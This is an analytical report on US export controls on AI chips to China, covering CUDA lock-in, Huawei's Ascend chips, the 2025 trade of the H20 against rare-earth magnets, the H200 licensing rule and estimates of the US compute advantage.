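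Beijing has since been open to some American chips. By July 2026 it was preparing to admit a limited number of H200s for companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek (Li, 2026, *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*). By October large Chinese companies were buying the RTX Pro 6000D, even though the regulator had told them to cancel their orders for it (China Money Network, 2026, *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage*). Beijing seems closer to rationing American chips than boycotting them, letting them in when the shortage becomes painful and holding them back when domestic makers need customers.

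### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. It creates lock-in, the cost of leaving a supplier, in several ways.

The most familiar part of CUDA is its libraries of ready-made code. A developer can multiply two large tables of numbers by calling a library function, without working out how thousands of small processors on the chip should share the job. Nvidia has been refining CUDA for nearly two decades, Just Security notes. Most AI researchers never call the libraries themselves, because they write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls them automatically. Huawei therefore has to do most of the work of replacing the libraries, since it can write an equivalent function once for everybody. Developers have extra work when a function is missing or doesn't work properly.

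A lab that switches chips also has to rework code it has tuned for its own models. A chip multiplies large tables of numbers by cutting them into tiles that fit in its small, fast on-chip memory. In a simplified example, two tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up 64 kilobytes. If another chip has only 48 kilobytes of this memory, the programmer has to shrink the tiles, perhaps to 96 by 96. The chip then uses each number it fetches 96 times instead of 128, so it has to fetch a third more data from slower memory. A lab may have many such routines, and has to rewrite and time each one again.

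Networking is harder to move, because the problems often appear only at full scale. Training software splits a model across thousands of chips and schedules when they exchange results, and labs have tuned both steps to Nvidia's links and switches. A program that runs well on eight Huawei chips can stall on 8,000. Inference usually needs far fewer chips for each copy of a model, which is one reason it is easier to move.

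Finally, engineers know CUDA's tools and its typical faults. A lab that switches has to retrain its staff or compete for the smaller number of people who know CANN, Huawei's equivalent platform.

Nobody seems to have estimated these items separately, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, gives overall estimates. One researcher thought moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips would add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. Moving an openly available model such as DeepSeek's might take a few developers several extra weeks, since others have already done much of the work. A difficult migration, in which the original code isn't visible, could take about ten engineers more than half a year.

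Ten engineers for half a year is five years of one person's work, which is a small expense for a company that buys chips by the tens of thousands. The delay probably hurts more than the wages. The sum also suggests who is locked in most tightly. A lab gains by switching if

n × (p − q) > F

where n is the number of chips' worth of work it has to do, p is the cost of each on Nvidia's hardware, q is the cost on the alternative (including any loss of speed) and F is the one-off cost of porting. Suppose porting costs $10 million and the alternative saves $1,000 a chip. Switching then pays only above 10,000 chips, so a large company may leave while a start-up stays.

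If a lab can't buy Nvidia's chips at all, the comparison no longer matters, and the lab must pay F or go without. It can't recover most of F afterward, so renewed access to Nvidia restores only part of the old lock-in. This supports the market-access side's complaint about bans, but it also weakens the case for the July reversal, which came after companies had begun to test the alternatives.

### Labs that have left, and labs that are trying to

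Just Security gives two examples of American companies that reduced their dependence on CUDA. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia's chips for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which Google designs. Anthropic also started on Nvidia's chips, but by 2025 it had moved most of its work off them. It was tuning its training for Amazon's Trainium chips while also using a mix of TPUs and Nvidia chips. No government had told either company to leave Nvidia, and Just Security concludes that Chinese labs, which do face political pressure, can probably do the same.

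The examples show that a rich lab with good engineers can solve the software problem, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen in China. Google could design its chips and models together, and Anthropic's supplier, Amazon, was also a major investor in the company. TPUs and Trainium chips also come from advanced factories that Huawei can't use, so a Chinese lab that ports its code to Ascend may still have to wait for the chips.

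Huawei is trying to make the move easier with a planned translation layer that, according to Rhodium Group, would let models written for CUDA run on Ascend chips. Such software redirects each call to a CUDA function to the nearest CANN equivalent. It can spare developers much of the rewriting, but it can't retune a routine whose tiles are the wrong size for the new chip, so a translated program may run slowly.

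Rhodium Group compares this with Huawei's phone operating system, HarmonyOS. It ran Android apps at first, which kept users while developers wrote native versions, and in 2024 Huawei launched a version without Android support. The comparison is encouraging for Huawei but imperfect, because a phone app may still be usable after losing some speed, while a training run that loses a third of its speed takes 50% longer.

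Another route is through software that Nvidia doesn't own. Many labs run their finished models on vLLM, an open-source program that handles users' requests. Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. With such support, a lab can switch chips and keep much of the software that runs on them.

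DeepSeek's experience shows that the transition to Chinese chips has been uneven. In August 2025 it released V3.1, which has a feature that improves performance on Chinese chips, but the company still depended on American chips for training. That December The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its next model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, a claim that Nvidia called "far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). By October 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly developing data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips.

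Training has also started to move to Chinese chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, told the South China Morning Post that it developed its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on local chips and reports that more Chinese labs are experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto them. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (Cao, 2026) reports that some large companies are also pursuing custom chips for particular AI tasks instead of general-purpose GPUs. Code written for those chips won't depend on CUDA.

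Chinese chips had passed half of the domestic market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). The October orders are perhaps the best evidence that CUDA matters. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's forthcoming RTX Pro 5500, even though workstation chips like it suit simpler jobs and Huawei's 910C was on the market. China Money Network attributes Nvidia's continued popularity partly to CUDA. The orders can't show how much CUDA contributed, though, because companies this short of chips might buy almost any chip they could get.

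On this evidence, lock-in is real for training, fairly weak for inference, and weakening in both. The H20 was mainly an inference chip, so Lutnick's plan relied on lock-in for the work where Chinese developers found it easiest to switch.

### Does scarcity push China to invest?

John Villasenor argues in the August 2025 Brookings commentary that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own. He accepts that Huawei was already investing but expects it to spend more when an American ban leaves it with more customers to win.

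Villasenor's less familiar argument concerns the "edge" of the network, meaning phones, laptops, cars and factory machines. He expects future AI to divide its work between these devices and data centres. Huawei has sold an enormous number of these devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which gives customers there a reason to choose its data-centre chips too. American chips will still win as long as they are much better, but if they are only slightly better, whole countries could end up with all-Huawei systems. He therefore wants American firms to sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, so that Huawei has less incentive to catch up.

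Events since then partly support him. China more than doubled its AI chip output in 2026, according to China Money Network, which expected a domestic supply of about 3.5 million chips, around a million of them made abroad. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) found that companies were shifting their spending to Chinese makers. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because Beijing was already paying for self-reliance while Nvidia could sell the H20 freely.

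Money may not be the main limit on Huawei's chip output. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest products. More orders won't produce more chips until SMIC has new production lines, and American controls restrict the equipment for them.

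Even if Villasenor is right that scarcity increases investment, a ban can still leave China with fewer chips for a long time. Suppose a ban denies China a million chips a year, and the investment it prompts adds 100,000 equally good chips to Chinese output in the first year, 200,000 in the second and so on. The extra output matches the annual loss in the tenth year, but China doesn't make up the accumulated loss until the nineteenth. If output instead rises by 300,000 a year, it passes the annual loss in the fourth year and makes up the total in the sixth. These invented numbers illustrate that the argument depends on how fast investment turns into chips.

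The argument about edge devices also depends on supply. Huawei's phones may help it sell data centres in Brazil or Kenya, but only once it has chips to spare. In late 2026 Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad because they couldn't get enough at home.

### A limit that rises with Chinese progress

Lutnick's aim of staying one step ahead of China implies a sliding-scale control, with an export limit that rises as Chinese chips improve. Rhodium Group criticises this approach for rewarding Chinese progress. If Washington set the limit 20% above the best Chinese chip, Huawei's 910C, which has a TPP of about 12,000, Nvidia could sell chips up to about 14,400. If Huawei then reached 20,000, the limit would rise to 24,000, and Chinese developers would gain from better chips from both companies.

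Like Heim, Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to hedge by buying Nvidia's chips while supporting Huawei. It concluded that the arrangement would remain unstable unless the United States removed its controls completely, which it thought unlikely.

A supporter of the sliding scale could answer that Beijing's incentives differ from Huawei's. Huawei gets its home market to itself once it passes a fixed limit, but under a sliding scale it always faces a slightly better American product. It therefore earns less from each advance, even as China gains more. This answer is sensible if Huawei depends on commercial profits, but much weaker if the state covers its losses.

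Beijing's conduct in 2025 also weakens Rhodium Group's objection a little, because the right to buy better American chips is a poor reward for a government that is telling companies not to buy them. However, the H20 may have been too weak to interest Beijing, and Beijing's limited opening to the H200 in 2026 suggests that chip quality made some difference.

### Is a delay worth having?

Just Security's comparison of chips with generators also applies to software. The owner of a generator can add a local one and eventually replace the original. A Chinese developer can likewise start with CUDA, later run Chinese software on the same American chips, and then use a mixture of American and Chinese hardware. On this view, sales speed up Chinese AI in the years when China most needs help, and then the dependence ends.

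The best reply accepts nearly all of this but holds that lock-in can be useful even if it is temporary. CANN will improve as demanding users find its faults and write code for it, and every year they spend on CUDA delays this. Just Security itself accepts that lock-in directs more investment towards the American system for as long as it lasts. There is also some evidence for the delay. Chinese companies had less reason to test Huawei's and Cambricon's chips while the H20 was available, and they stepped up their tests only after the April ban.

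Nvidia's sales can slow Huawei's adoption, though, only if they take users away from Huawei, which is unlikely while it sells every chip it can make. They might instead change who its users are. If DeepSeek and Alibaba can buy American chips, more of Huawei's output may go to state-owned companies with simpler needs, and its engineers would learn less from those customers. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and Beijing can limit it by telling the best labs to use Chinese hardware.

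The downside of the delay is easier to see. When the Chinese company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored it 50 out of 100 and said a lack of computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. For a developer in that position, more Nvidia chips would mean a better model now. They would also shorten Huawei's waiting list, but might not reduce its sales.

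## Chips and rare earths in the trade talks of 2025

In July 2025 American officials also said the United States had offered China the H20 chip as part of a deal for rare-earth magnets. This reason for the chip's return was unrelated to Huawei or software, and it implied that the export control could be traded like a tariff.

Rare earths are 17 metals that occur in many countries but are hard to separate from one another. Nearly all their value comes from their use in strong permanent magnets, which go into car motors, wind turbines, weapons and data centres. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's analysis *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

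### From the April tariffs to the magnet deal

In early April 2025 President Trump announced steep new tariffs. China retaliated on April 4, in part by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. On April 9 Trump raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125%, and the US government sent Nvidia its letter about the H20 the same day. Chinese magnet exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants.

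The United States then sought more leverage of its own by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts to China. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls. Negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June.

On June 9 a senior official said the United States was willing to lift controls on certain chips in exchange for rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied this two days later, telling a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths." He added that the administration had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025).

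On July 15 Bessent called the same restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025).

### What the record supports

Lutnick's statement and Bessent's denial could both be true, because Bessent may have meant only that nobody had swapped one item directly for another. Asked again in July whether there had been a quid pro quo, he called the H20 "part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted, which is hard to distinguish from a trade. His July account rules out the possibility that negotiators added the H20 after he spoke to the Senate. Fortune (2025) reports that the two sides signed the deal in late June, but the Geneva and London talks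 were both over by the time of his denial.

The record therefore supports the claim that the H20 licences were part of the settlement by July, since Bessent, Lutnick and David Sacks all said so. There is much less evidence that the control was meant for bargaining from the start. In April the government told Nvidia that it was worried about Chinese supercomputers, and the leaders of the House committee on China had been warning about the H20 since January. But the letter went out during a tariff fight, and Rhodium Group notes that the government had still not issued a formal rule by July. The control probably began as a security measure, and negotiators used it later when they needed something to offer. Huang's meeting with Trump in July may also have mattered.

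Bessent also said in the same July interview that the H20 could go to China if Huawei already had an equivalent chip. This justification is hard to reconcile with the magnet deal, because a chip that China can already match isn't much of a concession. Beijing's later instructions not to buy the H20 also suggest that it did not value the chip highly.

China may have valued the precedent more. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for over 40 years to make American national security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded".

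### Foundational and transactional controls

Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, which limit what China can build, from transactional controls, which exist for bargaining. Its example of a foundational control is the limits on chipmaking equipment. The restrictions on chip-design software were transactional, and the United States soon withdrew them. Rhodium Group leaves open whether the H20 restriction was foundational or transactional.

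It is hard for one control to do both jobs. Suppose the United States thinks a control is worth S to its security, and China offers something worth M to have it lifted. The United States should accept if

M > S

Washington has to persuade Beijing that S is low enough for a realistic offer to exceed it, while persuading allies that S is high enough to justify matching controls that will lose their companies sales too. Padilla expected allies to ask why they should restrict chipmaking equipment when Washington was prepared to trade such restrictions away. A control that Washington is willing to trade away also gives Beijing a reason to create new threats and then demand concessions for removing them. But Washington gains nothing in a negotiation from a control it will never lift, however much China wants it removed.

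Trading away a security measure can still be rational. Governments give up useful weapons in arms treaties, and a limit on one mid-range chip could be worth less than keeping car factories open. Washington could also declare some controls permanently non-negotiable and bargain with the rest. But such a declaration would be harder to believe after officials presented the H20 restriction as a security measure in April and as a negotiating tool in July. The 25% payment that the government later attached to H200 sales raises a similar doubt.

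### The wider controls of October

On September 29 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklists to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted companies (Jones Day, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls*, 2025). Without such a rule, a blacklisted company can buy restricted goods through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

On October 9, China announced much wider export controls, adding five more rare earths and claiming authority over goods made abroad. According to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*, a foreign product would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A $10,000 machine containing $10 of Chinese rare earths would need one. The approach resembles America's foreign direct product rule.

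Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, told Fortune (2025) that American industry could feel the strain within six to twelve months. Some carmakers had stockpiled rare earths, but Ross called the amounts "a rounding error".

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. The United States would cut tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year.

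The list includes no AI chip sales. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China but not its Blackwell chips, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Blackwell sales were not "on the table right now", according to Hawkins and Xiao (2025), in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China*. But the United States did trade away an export control, the Affiliates Rule, at least for a year, after the rule had lasted only six weeks. The rule was arguably closer to a foundational control than the H20 restriction, because it closed a way around many other limits.

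In return, the United States got an uneven supply of rare earths. According to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, China sent the United States 333 tons of yttrium in the eight months before the April restrictions and 17 tons in the eight months after. Yttrium protects jet engines from heat. In November 2025, with the truce in force, magnet shipments to Europe were up 60% from a year earlier, while American imports fell 11%.

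### What rare earths do to the chokepoint case

The chokepoint case weighs the security gained by withholding chips against the revenue lost. Rare earths add the cost of retaliation, which can be very large. The IEA estimates that the October controls, if China fully enforced them, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. (This is the value of the goods that depend on rare earths, not a forecast of losses.)

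Carrying out the threat would cost China little in lost sales. Robyn Mak, a Reuters columnist, notes in The Sun that buyers worldwide spent only about $3.5 billion on rare earths in 2024. Nvidia's sales of H20 chips alone exceeded that amount in early 2025.

Refusing to bargain over chips would not have removed the danger, because Beijing had linked minerals to chips before Trump's negotiators did. In December 2024, when the Biden administration was still widening its chip controls, China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

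*Chained to China* (2025), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that Beijing's hold on supply chains could constrain American policy choices. CSIS thinks it has already constrained them repeatedly. Chip controls therefore do the United States more harm as long as it depends on Chinese magnets. This doesn't undermine the claims that China is short of AI chips and that more of them would improve its AI.

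### Which chokepoint lasts longer?

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, concludes that America's leverage would outlast China's if both countries used theirs to the full. High prices and fear of another cut-off bring new rare-earth suppliers into the market, and Western countries already know how to refine the metals. Chips are harder to replace, because China would have to catch up in design, equipment and software at once while the leaders kept improving.

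Estimates differ on how soon other countries can replace Chinese rare earths. The Washington Examiner reports that Bessent said the day after the South Korea meeting that it would take no more than 12 to 24 months, while a common estimate for domestic production is ten years or more. Bessent's figure looks far too optimistic. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) finds that China's share of refining fell to 85% in 2025 and projects that it will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Replacing Chinese magnets will take longer. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key magnet-making process, at a reported price more than ten times higher.

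Even modest progress weakens China's threat, though. With the same illustrative value of ε = 5, the formula for losing a dominant supplier gives a rise in the buyer's costs of 83% if the supplier had 91% of the market, 61% if it had 85%, and 35% if it had 70%. The formula probably understates the danger for materials such as yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, which have few producers outside China.

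| | China's rare earths and magnets | American and allied AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One country dominates refining and magnets; producers in Australia, Malaysia, Japan and the United States are expanding | A few companies in several countries; Nvidia and AMD design, TSMC manufactures, three firms make the memory |
| Time to replace | One to two years according to Bessent; ten or more by the common estimate | No agreed date; Mak doubts that China can competitively make chips beyond a generation TSMC reached in 2018 without ASML's best machines |
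| Stockpiles | Several months for some American defence manufacturing; about a year at Hyundai and Kia, according to Camba | Chips already in use keep running for years, but stocks run down as demand grows |

The stockpiles help explain why China did so well in the 2025 talks. A car factory has to stop when it runs out of magnets, as some did within two months of the April controls, but a data centre that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones. Camba may be right that America's leverage would last longer, but a negotiator facing factory closures within a year can't wait to benefit from it. China's control is also simpler to operate because only one government decides, while the United States needs the Netherlands, Japan and others to keep their equipment controls in place.

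### Spend the leverage or keep it?

Defenders of trading chip controls for concessions can argue that leverage is useless if a country never uses it, and that American leverage is shrinking as Huawei improves. Suppose a cut-off would do China 100 units of harm today, and Huawei's progress reduces that harm by a quarter each year. After three years a cut-off would do only about 42 units of harm, so it makes sense to trade the controls early for something useful. ChinaTalk applies the same logic to Beijing, which has reason to use its leverage over rare earths while the United States still depends on Chinese supply.

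The argument is right about leverage as a means of changing China's behaviour. But an export control also keeps chips out of China for as long as it is in force, even if nobody mentions it in a negotiation. Trading it away early gives up several years of that effect.

A better defence is that the deal gave the United States time to develop supplies outside China. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over a decade, while a stockpile covering a year's exposed imports would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. If selling a limited number of mid-range chips keeps China exporting magnets until those supplies exist, the United States could end up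 less vulnerable than it was before the deal. Mak also argues that mutual dependence works as a "circuit-breaker", because each side knows that escalation will hurt it.

The most serious objection is that the United States can't take back chips it has delivered. Suppose it sells China 500,000 chips that last five years in return for a year's supply of magnets, and Beijing stops the magnet shipments after that year. American factories will have used up their magnets, while China will have four more years of computing from its chips. Washington could cancel only future sales. Delivering the chips in small batches and stockpiling magnets while they are available would both limit the loss.

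This danger remained mostly theoretical for the H20 because so few of the chips were delivered. Washington's willingness to bargain over technology controls set a precedent that is harder to undo, and Rhodium Group expected Beijing to press for further concessions as a result.

Washington has still kept some freedom to act. On November 16, 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi in Shenzhen, his administration issued a rule restricting China's access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on November 24 it extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing still had a "re-escalation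 switch" if the next American measure went further.

Earlier that month China had extended its pause on the October 2025 controls, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports, and the United States had extended its own pause on the Affiliates Rule. Both extensions run out on January 10, 2027.

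## The H200 decision of December 2025: how much computing power would sales add?

On December 8, 2025, less than six weeks after a truce that did not cover AI chips, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, and the government would take a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and no Chinese company could yet make a chip that matched it.

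How much the sales would add to China's computing power depends on how many chips Nvidia ships and how many China would otherwise have made itself. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Both ranges combine different assumptions, some better supported than others.

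### A Blackwell refused, an H200 approved

In November the administration had decided against selling China a newer chip, the rumoured B30A, and Trump had said that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. In August he had said he might let China have a Blackwell with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. The B30A fitted that description, with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. An earlier IFP report, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), explains that halving a chip's performance achieves little because a Chinese lab could buy twice as many B30As and match an American cluster for about 20% more money.

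The H200 isn't much weaker than the B30A, which Trump refused to allow. It has about 88% of the B30A's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It also has 20% more memory bandwidth, as McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that opposes the sales. The B30A's main advantages would have been better value for money and support for 4-bit arithmetic.

McGuire attributes the H200 decision partly to a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", repeating the platform argument.

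### What the January rule requires

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, by moving the H200 and less powerful chips to case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, the seller must certify several things to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- The exports won't delay any American customer's order for any of the seller's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
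- The total processing performance of that product sent to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received since its launch.
- The chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer will screen anyone who rents time on them. The seller also has to list remote users from China and seven other countries.
- Cloud companies won't pass on model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
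- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States, though it may test only a sample.

BIS promises to check these certifications routinely, but the seller has to get much of the information about users from the Chinese buyer. The condition on model weights looks especially hard to enforce, because weights are a file that anyone with access can copy.

The volume condition is easier to check. If American customers had received a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit rises as American customers buy more H200s, but they may buy few once they have moved on to newer chips.

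The rule doesn't mention the 25% payment, which the government appears to collect as an import duty. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the United States simultaneously raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that applications to ship these chips to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States, where customs can tax it and a laboratory can test it. This route also avoids a direct tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

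### Why training on H200s costs about 50% more

How the H200 compares with a Blackwell chip depends heavily on the number format. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 different values, while FP4 uses 4 bits, which allows only 16. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise, and too much imprecision makes a model worse. The H200 can't calculate in FP4, while the B300, a Blackwell chip, is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

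The institute's main comparison is in FP8 because labs were hardly using FP4 for training yet. In FP8, an eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion operations a second and an H200 server performs 16 quadrillion. A Chinese lab would need 2.25 H200 servers to match each B300 server, with each H200 server priced at about 55% of a B300 server. The following comparison is based on the institute's figures for prices, power and the usual division of costs, and sets the American cluster's total cost at 100.

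| Cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster of equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
| Networking between servers | 19 | 43 |
| Energy | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

The institute rounds the extra cost to 50%. Networking accounts for more than half of it, because more than twice as many servers must exchange data. The estimate came out a day before Trump announced the 25% fee. If the fee raised server prices by the full 25%, the H200 cluster would cost about 167. That would matter to a lab with a fixed budget, but the institute expects Beijing to pay part of the difference.

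If American labs learn to train in FP4, the same calculation puts the cost of an H200 cluster at about 4.4 times that of an equally fast B300 cluster, which would be a much more serious handicap. In late 2025, the institute's industry contacts thought it was still unclear whether labs could train purely in FP4.

Hardware support for FP4 arithmetic matters less for inference, because an H200 can store a model's weights in FP4 and convert them to FP8 for the arithmetic. This halves the amount of data it has to read compared with storing the weights in FP8. A model with 70 billion weights would take up 35 gigabytes instead of 70, and the H200 could read it in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 14.6.

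Nvidia advertises one Blackwell system as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. The institute divides this by 2 because labs weren't yet using FP4 at scale, by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper, and by 3.5 because it assumes Chinese engineers could make up for the H200's poorer networking by linking the chips in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. That leaves the Blackwell system about 1.7 times as fast per dollar. The networking assumption is the most doubtful. The institute's contacts expected that without such links, typical large models would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s as on Blackwell chips.

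### The nine scenarios

The institute built its H200 estimates on the model in its October report about the B30A. That model assumes that American firms will produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s in 2026, while China makes the equivalent of 167,000. American buyers get three-quarters of whatever China doesn't buy or smuggle, and buyers in partner countries get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is

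0.75 × 6,890,000 / 167,000 ≈ 31

The nine scenarios vary how many American chips China obtains and whether supply is elastic. Elastic supply means that manufacturers can make extra chips for China. If supply is inelastic, every chip for China leaves one fewer for everybody else. These are the October results, for sales of the B30A:

| What China obtains | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
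|---|---|---|
| No American chips | 31 | 31 (the same scenario) |
| 4% of American chips, all smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of the whole American industry's planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 (China is ahead) |

The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% would apply if Chinese companies stockpiled chips as they did chipmaking equipment in 2024. The last row is the hardest to believe, because companies such as Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their own chips, would have to start supplying China too.

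For the H200, the institute assumes that China spends the same amount but gets only 70% as much compute for it, with subsidies of up to $15 billion on top. It also assumes that China smuggles in some Blackwells. It calculates everything twice, once assuming that American labs use the extra speed of FP4 and once assuming that they don't.

| | FP4 speed not used | FP4 speed used |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
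| Unlimited H200 exports, mildest scenario | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, most extreme scenario | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The institute's summary combines the two columns into a single range with exports, 6.7 to 1.2, with a slightly different lower end. Its main text attributes the range of 4.0 to 1.3 to labs that *are* using FP4. That must be a mistake, because FP4 helps the side with more Blackwells and so produces the larger American lead.

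The figures of 21 and 49 follow from the October model. When the institute measures performance in FP8, the B300's score falls by a third and the Chinese chips' scores stay the same, so the American advantage drops from 31 times to just under 21. The institute then assumes that 70% of new American compute could run three times as fast in FP4. This multiplies the American total by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3) and raises the advantage to about 49.

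Comparing the top row with the others exaggerates the effect of exports, because only the top row excludes smuggling. In the October model, smuggling alone cuts the lead from 31 to 11.7. Adding the October report's 4% smuggling rate to the FP8 calculation, without any legal sales, gives a lead of about 10. The mildest export scenario would therefore reduce the lead from about 10 to 4, which is a large fall but much smaller than one from 21 to 4.

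The institute also assumed that China's domestic chips would lack FP4. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, calculates twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The figure of 49 is therefore probably too high.

These ratios all describe a single year's production. China also owns chips from earlier years, including American ones that it bought legally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a share that had been falling.

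### What exports can displace

The market-access case relies on American chips displacing Chinese ones, but imports can't displace more chips than China makes. Suppose the United States gains 100 units of compute in a year and exports a further 25 to China. The table shows the American advantage if China makes 3 units itself and if it makes 40.

| China's own production | No exports | 25 units exported, no displacement | 25 units exported, as much displacement as possible |
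|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If China makes 3 units, displacement hardly matters, because even if the exports wiped out the whole Chinese industry, China would have swapped 3 units for 25. If it makes 40, the 25 imported units could replace 25 Chinese ones, which would leave the ratio at 2.5 and give American firms the revenue. Apparent disagreements about displacement may come from different estimates of how much China can produce.

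The long-run argument is that losing customers now would slow Huawei later. That could matter a great deal if China would otherwise go from 3 to 40 within a few years. But the argument works only if a lack of orders is holding Huawei back, and most of the evidence points to a shortage of parts.

### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some are for dies and others for finished chips. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a finished Ascend 910C contains two of them alongside its memory. McGuire cites an assessment by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000.

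Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The plans then changed, and in March 2026 the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported that Huawei meant to ship around 750,000 of a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, which ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order.

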